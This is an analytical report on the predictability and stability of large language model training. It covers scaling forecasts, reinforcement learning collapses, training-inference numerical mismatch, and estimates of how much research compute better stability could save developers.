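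Small runs may predict a large model's loss without predicting what it can do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on some tasks start to improve only once the loss falls below a certain level. If all the small models are above that level, their scores can't be used to predict when the improvement will start. Where scores improve smoothly, forecasts can be fairly good. Heineman and colleagues report errors of about 2 to 3 percent on four benchmarks for a 13-billion-parameter model.

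Small models can also rank the options in the wrong order. The K2 Team compared three mixtures of training data for *K2-Horizon*. In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture with the most instruction-style examples scored highest, at 40.5 on average, and the one with the most web text scored lowest, at 36.6. The team then trained 33 small models on each mixture, extrapolated their losses to the full 31 billion parameters and converted them into benchmark scores. This forecast reversed the order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one.

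The team followed the forecast. It may well have been right, but it extrapolated to about 340 times the most data used in any small run, and the team didn't train the rejected mixtures at full size to check.

Scores can even drop sharply while the loss looks normal. Early in mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 model dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The training loss didn't spike. By the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. The team doesn't explain the drop, so it could reflect a change in how the model formatted its answers more than a loss of ability. An engineer who saw only that checkpoint might have stopped a healthy run.

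Forecasts also depend on the software working the same way at every size. Small models can reproduce many kinds of instability, but not a bug that depends on the number of chips or on how the software divides the work among them. The 1.8-billion-parameter Cerebras run had a bug of this kind. Problems with the data can also go unnoticed until the large run. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's researchers reportedly discovered that their data was less varied than the smaller runs had suggested. Forecasts of pre-training loss don't cover the reinforcement learning that comes later.

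### What better forecasts save

The best-measured saving is in choosing settings. Bergsma and colleagues tested several values of weight decay on models with 1.7 and 3.3 billion parameters. Comparing partial loss curves with predicted ones let them pick a nearly optimal value after 30 percent of training for the smaller model and 10 percent for the larger. Picking the run with the lowest loss so far didn't work reliably. With five candidates, stopping all at 30 percent and finishing only the best takes 5 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2 full runs' worth of computing instead of 5.

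Experiments small enough for a scaling law can be very cheap. Even if all 99 models in the K2 Team's comparison of data mixtures had been as large as the largest and had used as much data, they would have taken only about 1 percent as much computing as pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. (This leaves out earlier runs, of up to 7 billion parameters, that the team used to convert losses into scores.)

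A trusted forecast could save the most by replacing trial runs of intermediate size. A developer that skips a trial at a tenth of the final compute saves 10 percent of the cost of the final run and the weeks the trial would have taken. But nobody has published a count of the trials that better forecasts have made unnecessary.

Earlier cancellation is worth less on average, because most runs don't need cancelling. In the Cerebras case, noticing the fault 90 percent of the way through the run meant repeating 30 percent of it. An alarm at 65 percent would have reduced that to 5 percent. If one run in ten had such a fault, the alarm would save an average of 2.5 percent of a run.

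Forecasts could also let a developer change several things at once. Testing changes one at a time is slow, and a single small test is often misleading. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study that ran the same training code 693 times and estimated that a test with one seed would make about one useless change in seven look like an improvement.

Several good changes combined are easier to distinguish from noise than one alone. Agrusa and colleagues improved the larger model by 0.36 points in four steps, an average of 0.09 points each. That average is about the smallest difference that a single pair of trillion-token runs can establish, so the evidence for the whole recipe is stronger than for some of its parts. If a developer can forecast the loss with all the changes combined, it can run one larger test and check whether the result is worse than forecast.

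The overall saving is hard to measure, even for the Cerebras team's own models. They matched the accuracy of BTLM, a 2023 model, with 75 percent less training compute, but they also used better data, so not all of the reduction came from predictable training. Frontier developers still need trial runs despite good forecasts. OpenAI carried out several very large ones before GPT-4.5, even though it had already forecast GPT-4's loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute.

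## Is reinforcement learning becoming predictable as well?

Reinforcement learning is becoming more predictable, but it is still less predictable than pre-training. Developers can forecast how well a stable run will perform on problems like the ones it trains on, up to about twice the computing already used. Forecasts for other abilities are less reliable, and some runs still collapse. Much of the instability comes from small numerical differences between two programs that should produce the same results, and engineers have found several partial remedies since 2025.

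### How a model learns from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem and software scores them. The optimizer then makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weights each answer by its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

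Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Reinforcement learning used to take little compute compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

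Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. In pre-training, a model processes all the tokens of a text at once, but when it writes an answer, it must finish each token before starting the next. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs only wrote answers, and the other 16 updated the model. A few very long answers can also delay a whole batch.

To keep the chips busy, developers use each batch of answers for several updates, or let some chips keep generating answers while others update the model. Either way, the model learns partly from answers that an older version wrote. Engineers call this staleness, and it makes training less stable.

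### How runs collapse

Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. It tends to fall during training as the model settles on what has worked. In an entropy collapse, the model stops trying alternatives. If the model has settled on an approach that works 1 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that all 16 attempts at a problem fail, in which case it learns nothing from them.

Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign. It fell in all the runs by Khatri and colleagues, including the successful ones. Two runs with different batch sizes had nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the one with larger batches did much better on separate tests.

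In a reward collapse, the scores themselves drop. One warning sign is that more answers are cut off at the length limit. In the same experiments, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off, and it didn't recover by itself. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also links instability to answer length, and proposes lowering the learning rate when the average answer suddenly gets longer.

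Returning to an earlier checkpoint may not rescue a reinforcement learning run that has collapsed. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes collapses at Alibaba's Qwen team that continued even after engineers did this and carefully adjusted the settings. In pre-training, by contrast, going back far enough usually gets a run past a loss spike.

Automatic monitors miss many failures. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested them on 100 failed training runs and 200 healthy ones in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026). With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41 percent of the failures in advance.

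### When two programs disagree about the same model

Developers use one program, the inference engine, to write answers quickly, and another, the training engine, to calculate updates. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training engine may therefore calculate updates for a model that behaves slightly differently from the one that wrote the answers.

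Let pₜ be the training engine's probability for token t and qₜ the inference engine's. For a whole answer of n tokens, the ratio between the two engines' probabilities is

(p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ).

If the training engine's probability is 0.1 percent higher for every token, the ratio after 10,000 tokens is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. If the differences are the same size but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the ratio typically stays within about 10 percent of 1.

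In practice, differences between the training and inference engines are usually tiny, but a few are large. Large differences are more common in mixture-of-experts models, because a rounding error can send a token to a different expert when two are nearly tied. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same answers through both engines with a 30-billion-parameter model. About 10 percent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

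*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the best evidence that this mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. It compares the same models trained with a standard inference engine and with a purpose-built one whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. With the standard engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, after which its score on a competition maths test fell from 29 to 7 percent. With the matching engine, the score reached 53 percent.

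In another experiment, the researchers checked whether updates had the intended effect on the model that writes the answers. With the standard engine, 17 percent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, compared with none with the matching engine. The experiments mainly used maths problems, so the mismatch may matter more or less in other kinds of training.

*Beyond Precision* offers a different explanation, that the mismatch grows with noisy gradients as the model changes rather than being a fixed numerical flaw. Both explanations could be true if rounding starts the mismatch and large updates amplify it.

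### Correcting or removing the mismatch

An obvious correction is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by p/q. But if the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training engine gives it 0.1, that token counts 100 times as much as usual. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured these ratios in a mixture-of-experts model. The exact correction removed the bias, but a few extreme tokens raised the theoretical upper bound on the noise more than twentyfold.

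Most developers therefore cap the ratio. Yu and colleagues use a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant the engineer chooses. If λ is 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1, but only 1.01 for one with probability 0.99, where even a small change in the ratio is suspicious. On all three of their models, this cap gave the highest average maths score of the methods they compared.

Qwen's group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) judges whole answers instead. It compares the updated model's probabilities with those of the version that wrote the answer, and takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

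s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

Here wₜ is the ratio for token t. If an above-average answer has 1,000 tokens, with one ratio of 100 and the rest equal to 1, then s = 1.0046. In Qwen's experiments, GSPO left above-average answers out of the update once s passed 1.0004, so it would have left this one out. GSPO discarded about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model learned faster with the same amount of computation. Qwen used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

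Other teams have had mixed results with GSPO. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a GRPO run crashed at step 120 with a best average score of 49, while GSPO reached 67. But several GSPO runs by Khatri and colleagues diverged partway through. Restarting from a checkpoint worked for the smaller models but not for a larger mixture-of-experts model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that removing the sequence-level weights hardly changed the learning curves as long as extreme answers were still excluded, so excluding those answers may be what helps.

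Routing replay records which experts each token used while the model wrote the answer, and makes the training engine use the same ones. Ma and colleagues found that this halved a standard measure of the mismatch, bringing it close to that of a model without experts, and slowed training by 3.45 percent. But the recorded routes go out of date as the router learns. *PR2* (2026) tries to solve this by predicting how the routes will change.

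Qwen's researchers first said that GSPO made replay unnecessary. Five months later, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that replay and clipping were both essential when a mixture-of-experts model used each batch for several updates. These experiments used a token-level method, so they don't directly contradict the earlier claim. The paper also reported that, once training was stable, models with different starting points ended up about equally good.

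More precise number formats can reduce the mismatch at its source. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends replacing bfloat16 with FP16, which is eight times as precise but covers a narrower range. Bfloat16's wider range made it attractive for pre-training, so the best format for pre-training may be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues that differences in low-level code and in how the engines divide work among chips matter just as much as precision.

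The two engines can be made to match exactly, but the software must then add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, which is usually slower. DeepSeek developed faster versions of such software for V4. An exact match may not always be necessary, since a careful combination of caps and discarded answers performed almost as well in the 2026 experiments.

DeepSeek also replaced part of V4's reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of other models. Distillation can provide a training signal for every token instead of one score per answer, which should make learning less noisy. But it can also cost less or combine several specialised models, so the change isn't in itself evidence that DeepSeek found reinforcement learning too unstable.

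### A forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a method whose results they could predict. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Their early comparisons began with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some methods became unstable beyond that, but they trained the stable ones for longer. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested most of those choices by reversing one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

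They describe each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of test answers that are correct after compute C. R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training loss, worked badly. Fitted to the first half of the longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 100 percent, while the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5 percent, and the run levelled off near 65 percent.

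The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of several runs and then continued training. The results stayed close to the forecasts. But the published values of A, B and C_mid imply that each run had already made about nine-tenths of its total gain when the forecast began:

| Run | Fitted up to, in GPU-hours | Forecast to, in GPU-hours | Share of total gain at the start of the forecast | Share at the end | Largest possible forecast rise, in points |
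|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% | 4.3 |
| 8B model, larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% | 5.7 |

For the longest run, a forecast of no further improvement would have been only about 3 points lower than the curve's forecast. Estimated ceilings differed by up to 1.5 points between repeated runs. The result is better evidence that the recipe can run for 100,000 GPU-hours without collapsing than that the curve can predict large gains.

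The curves may be more useful for choosing between methods. The larger batch learned more slowly at first but had a ceiling of 64.5 percent, compared with 61 for the standard one. An engineer comparing early scores would have chosen the wrong batch size. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in an early version of the recipe. Numerical errors in this stage can therefore limit how good the model becomes even if they don't make the run collapse.

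However, the curve can't be used to predict a collapse. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so extending its early curve would have been misleading.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the exercise with a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted the curve to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice as much computing as at step 200. Forecasts for maths and for average scores were reliable, but those for coding and planning were much less so.

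They also fitted a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both laws matched the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, a model trained only on maths followed the simpler law more closely, while one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. The early data therefore couldn't show whether the gains were about to run out, which is what a developer most needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a longer run.

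*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also says that researchers can't estimate the ceiling reliably until a run has nearly levelled off. But it found that models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. A good forecast of pre-training loss may therefore help predict those scores.

Ordinary runs are harder to forecast than those with a carefully tuned recipe. Zhao and colleagues gave forecasters the first 20 percent of each public training run and scored their forecasts from 0 (no better than repeating the last value) to 1 (perfect). The best curve-fitting method scored 0.66 on pre-training but only 0.13 on reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5, which could also read each run's settings and code, scored 0.70 on pre-training and 0.43 on reinforcement learning.

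Longer extrapolations are less settled. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested its laws at 10 to 100 times the computing used to fit them and concluded that no such law holds for every kind of task. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a law for models that learn to use tools over many steps, using sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but didn't check it at 70 billion or more, where frontier developers would need it.

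## What share of a developer's spending could stability save?

Removing the waste from final training runs would probably save a frontier developer at most about 3 percent of its research compute, because those runs use only a small part of that compute. The saving could be 10 to 30 percent if developers do much of their other computing because they can't trust large runs. No developer has published the figures needed to settle this.

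### The split between final runs and everything else

Denain and Wu (2026) give the best estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI. They compared three developers' spending on research compute with the probable cost of training the models those developers released.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
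|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to publish their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Neither published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of arithmetic operations each model needed:

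cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They estimated that pre-training runs achieve 15 to 35 percent of that peak speed, a share known as utilisation. A model that needed 10²⁴ operations would therefore have cost $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price.

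To allow for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values. Each time, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, reasoning that both depend mainly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore affects every model in the same direction and doesn't average out.

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. That model's final training run cost between $5 million and $51 million, or 4 to 36 percent of the company's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives almost the same research compute, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that is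 right, a full year's spending was higher and MiniMax's share was below 22.6 percent.

Denain and Wu also put utilisation for reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in the main text but at 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The middle values of these ranges differ about threefold, so the estimated cost of that stage would too.

OpenAI's total is partly a guess. Investor documents from September 2024 showed $3 billion for training that year and a $1 billion charge for research compute, the cost of which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share would be 8 percent.

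Epoch's chart shows about $400 million of this total going to GPT-4.5 and $80 million to other released models, according to the news site AIgazine. GPT-4.5 could have cost anywhere from $200 million to $750 million, so released models' share of the total could be between 6 and 17 percent.

Developers train a model months before they release it, so the final runs' share also depends on the length of that gap. Denain and Wu assumed one quarter. Epoch's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year, or grown by about a third every quarter. If the real gap was two quarters, the matching research budget was smaller and the final runs' share was about a third higher.

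Final runs also account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Suppose final runs achieve 30 percent utilisation and everything else 15 percent. OpenAI's final runs would then account for 9.6 percent of the spending but 17.5 percent of the operations. The share of spending is the right one to use for costs.

### What the newer figures add

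Final training runs probably took a smaller share of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2025. Epoch AI projected that the company would spend $9 billion on research compute that year. GPT-5's final run also used less computing than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI again spent $480 million on final runs, that was about 5 percent of its research compute spending. Epoch expected the next flagship model to use more computing than GPT-4.5, so the share may have risen since.

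Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing contains newer figures, but it doesn't list the cost of final training runs separately. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Unless the cost of final runs rose as fast, their share of this spending fell.

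SpaceX's filing is less useful. Its AI segment combines xAI with the social network X, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) explains. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the segment's 2025 loss at $6.4 billion, which covers both building the Colossus data centres and training Grok. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so its data centre costs are no longer a reliable measure of what it spends on its own models.

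### A simple cost model

The sceptic's estimate of the possible saving was f × w, where f is the final runs' share of research compute and w is the wasted share of those runs. With OpenAI's f of 0.096 and a w of 0.10, the saving is

0.096 × 0.10 = 0.0096,

or about 1 percent. The same w gives 2.3 percent for MiniMax and 1.2 percent for Z.ai. The 10 percent is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since large developers have reported losing 3 to 7 percent of their time and Reflection lost about 28 percent of its possible training if slow restarts count. With those values, the saving at OpenAI would be between 0.3 and 2.7 percent.

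This covers only runs that eventually succeed. Now suppose that each attempt at a final run fails with probability q, and that a failed attempt uses a fraction d of the run's budget before the developer gives up. The chance of at least one failure is q, the chance of at least two is q², and so on. The expected number of failures before a success is therefore

q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q).

Each failure costs d of a run, so the expected extra cost, as a share of research compute, is

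f × q × d / (1 − q).

With q = 0.3 and d = 0.5, there are 0.43 failures per success on average, which use compute equal to 21 percent of a run's, or about 2 percent of OpenAI's research compute.

| Chance that an attempt fails | Budget used before it fails | Extra cost at OpenAI's f | Extra cost at MiniMax's f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 50% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 4.1% | 9.7% |
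| 50% | 50% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| 50% | 100% | 9.6% | 22.6% |

In the rows where a failed attempt uses its full budget, the model finishes training but turns out to be too weak to release. Such a run costs twice as much as one that fails halfway, so a fault that doesn't show in the loss curve can be more expensive than a divergence.

Both q and d are assumptions, because developers don't say how many flagship runs they abandon. The formula also treats attempts as independent, but finding the cause of one failure lowers the chance of the next, and an undiscovered bug can ruin several attempts in a row. A developer may also get something from a failed run, such as a usable checkpoint or a better understanding of its data.

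### Where the failed runs are hidden

The strongest objection to these small numbers is that f leaves out most of what instability might cost. Epoch counts only the runs that directly produced released models, so spending on a large run abandoned halfway falls in the other 80 to 90 percent, as does spending on trial runs to reduce the risk of failure. A developer with many failed runs would therefore have a low f, and f × w would make stability look unimportant for the developer that needed it most.

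Some of the waste within successful runs may also be missing from f. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 covers the whole length of the run, including any lost time. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai are instead calculated from the number of operations. If that number includes only the training each company kept, the steps it rolled back are in the remainder too.

Let u be the share of the remainder that exists because large runs are unpredictable. Perfect predictability would then save u × (1 − f) on top of the waste in final runs.

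| Developer | Saving from 10% waste in final runs | Saving if a tenth of the rest is due to unpredictability | Saving if a third of the rest is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.0% | 9.0% | 30.1% |
| MiniMax | 2.3% | 7.7% | 25.8% |
| Z.ai | 1.2% | 8.8% | 29.2% |

These savings already include abandoned runs, so adding the extra cost from the formula for failed attempts would count those runs twice.

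At OpenAI in 2024, a tenth of the remainder was about $450 million, slightly more than the cost of GPT-4.5's final run, and a third was about $1.5 billion. Abandoned runs alone could hardly account for a third. If every failure came halfway through, OpenAI would have needed about six failed attempts for each success. Even a tenth would require nearly two. A value of u as high as a third is therefore plausible only if most of it consists of trial runs and repeated experiments.

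OpenAI's large trial runs for GPT-4.5 show how much trials could add. If there were three, and each used a tenth of the final run's compute, they cost about $120 million, or 2.3 percent of the year's spending on research compute. If each used a third, they cost about $390 million, or 8 percent. Large enough trials for one model could therefore almost account for the lower value of u on their own.

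The investor documents are consistent with a larger saving. OpenAI described $3 billion of its 2024 spending as training, but the final runs of its released models cost only about $480 million. The remaining $2.5 billion would have paid for six more runs the size of GPT-4.5. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, and the $2.5 billion could include data generation or work on models released later.

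A developer may also choose not to release a model that works. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses a model known only as Model 2, which did better than Anthropic's earlier models on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers. He suggests that Anthropic may have kept it back because it is specialised for internal work, or because it is too capable or dangerous to release. The cost of training it would count towards the remainder, but better stability would not have saved any of that money.

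Much of the rest is exploration, which would continue even if no large run ever failed. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip some of this exploration by learning from the leaders, which should raise f. MiniMax's high share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. If exploration explains most of the difference between companies, f is a better measure of how original their research is than of how stable their training is.

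### Faults in the experiments themselves

Stability could also save money in the remainder by making the experiments run more smoothly. Denain and Wu list waits between runs, failed jobs and debugging among the reasons that research uses chips less efficiently than final training. If better software recovered 5 percent of this spending, OpenAI would save

0.904 × 0.05 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percent of its research compute. That is more than four times the saving from removing 10 percent waste in the final runs.

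Hardware faults probably cause little of this loss, though. Meta's estimate for very large clusters implies one interruption per 1,250 GPU-days. At that rate, an experiment on 100 GPUs would stop about once every 12 days, and only those 100 GPUs would be idle. Idle time in small experiments is more likely to come from scheduling, or from researchers who haven't yet decided what to run next, and tools that restart a 100,000-GPU job faster wouldn't reduce it.

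### Idle clusters and staff

The cost of a stopped run is proportional to the size and price of its cluster. Epoch's central estimate is that GPT-4.5's final run cost about $3.2 million a day. Newer clusters cost far more. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, which is about $30 million a day, or $11 per chip-hour. Patel puts this at about twice the going rate for short-term rentals and attributes the premium to large developers' need for security and many chips in one place. Each of these chips also does more computation than the ones OpenAI used in 2024.

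If a training run on that cluster stopped for a week and the chips sat idle, the developer would lose about $210 million. But the developer can often give the chips other work. Anthropic says in its filing that it treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could in principle use the chips to run experiments or serve customers until the run resumes. How much this helps depends on how quickly the software can switch, and a ten-minute interruption is probably too short for a switch.

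For a developer that is short of chips, an hour of recovered chip time should also be worth more than its rental price. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and that it earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 while spending $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of serving costs. A few more chips would earn less than this average, since Anthropic presumably serves its most profitable customers first.

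Staff costs matter more at smaller companies. Epoch's breakdown gives these figures, which include pay in shares:

| Company and period | Research compute | Staff costs | Staff costs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $5.3 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $12 million |

Suppose a failed run keeps a third of the staff from other useful work for a month. At MiniMax, that would cost about $1.8 million in pay, or 1.3 percent of its spending on research compute over the nine months. At Z.ai, it would cost $4 million, or 2.2 percent of six months' spending on research compute. On that assumption, one such delay could cost as much in pay as a year of ordinary interruptions costs in computing.

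At the frontier, chips cost far more than staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its staff costs for training aren't public, but if a team of 200 cost $1 million per person per year, a lost month would cost about $17 million in pay. That is roughly what Google pays SpaceX to rent its cluster for half a day.

### From research compute to the whole budget

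Developers also pay for staff, marketing and serving customers, so any saving is a smaller share of their total spending. Research compute made up 45 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 59 percent of Z.ai's in Epoch's breakdown.

Epoch relied on a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. Anthropic's IPO prospectus later showed total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for that year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Training therefore made up about a third of the total.

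OpenAI's proportion was similar, if leaked accounts are right. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the accounts to the journalist Ed Zitron and says the Financial Times verified them. The accounts show costs of $34 billion in 2025. About $10.6 billion of that went to Microsoft for research and development, most likely for computing, according to Jason vs the Noise's *The leaked OpenAI numbers are a brutal frontier-economics lesson* (2026). That is 31 percent of the total and somewhat more than the $9 billion Epoch had projected.

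Research compute is 31 to 59 percent of a developer's spending, so saving 1 percent of it would save 0.3 to 0.6 percent of the whole budget. If a tenth of the remaining research compute is also due to unpredictability, the saving is 3 to 6 percent of the budget. If a third is, the saving is roughly 10 to 18 percent.

Even the smallest of these is a lot of money at the largest companies. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of that went to research, 1 percent of the research spending would be $250 million. That would easily pay for a large team of engineers working only on stability, so it makes sense for OpenAI to invest in it even if it lowers total costs only slightly.

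### The disclosure that would help most

More precise goodput figures would barely narrow the range. At OpenAI's f, raising the waste in final runs from 3 to 28 percent changes the saving by 2.4 percentage points of research compute. With waste at 10 percent, raising f from 6 to 17 percent changes it by about 1 point. But raising u, the share of the remainder due to unpredictability, from a tenth to a third changes it by 21 points.

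The most useful disclosure would therefore be a breakdown of a year's research compute by purpose, with separate totals for abandoned large runs, trials of a planned final run, and finished models that the developer chose not to release. Developers could publish these totals without saying what they were testing.

Anthropic has shown that it can classify its compute in this way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes compute allocation as one of three things to measure and plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic sorted one week of its research compute in July 2026 and found that 6 percent went to safety work. A single week would give a misleading figure for stability work, because the split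 probably differs greatly before, during and after a flagship run.

Even with a full year's figures, someone would have to judge how much of the spending on trials went towards checking stability. An engineer may run a trial both to check that training stays stable and to see whether a new design is any good, and only the first reason disappears when large runs become predictable. A developer could estimate the stability share by comparing its spending on trials before and after its forecasts improved.

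## How does stability compare with the other drivers of progress?

Removing 10 percent waste from the largest training runs would be worth about four to eight weeks of growth in spending on them. A developer can remove the waste only once, while spending grows and chips, data and algorithms improve every year. Stability is worth much more if larger runs would fail without new fixes, or if it lets developers trust smaller experiments.

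### A single saving against yearly growth

If a developer cuts the compute it needs by a share s, the same budget goes 1/(1 − s) times as far. Something that grows by a factor g each year produces the same gain after

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

years. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run had cost 2.4 times as much each year since 2016. At that rate, a 10 percent saving equals 0.12 years of growth, or about six weeks.

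Newer figures for this growth differ. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 3.5-fold a year, which would make the saving worth a little over four weeks. That fits the page's other numbers, since training compute has grown fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, and 5/1.49 is about 3.4. But a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the record cost of a training run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubled each year, which would make the saving worth eight weeks.

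Growth may also slow down. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models a future in which each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of chips adds a year to the time needed for the next expansion. If spending grew only 1.5-fold a year, a 10 percent saving would be worth about 13 weeks. Developers could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving those runs a bigger share of the chips. Final runs would then use a larger share of research compute than the roughly one-tenth they used at OpenAI in 2024, so waste in them would matter more.

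Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed falls to a third each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of those researchers later raised his guess to about a tenfold improvement a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

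| What improves or grows | Factor per year | Time to match a 1% saving | Time to match a 10% saving | Time to match a 30% saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 9 days | 14 weeks | 47 weeks |
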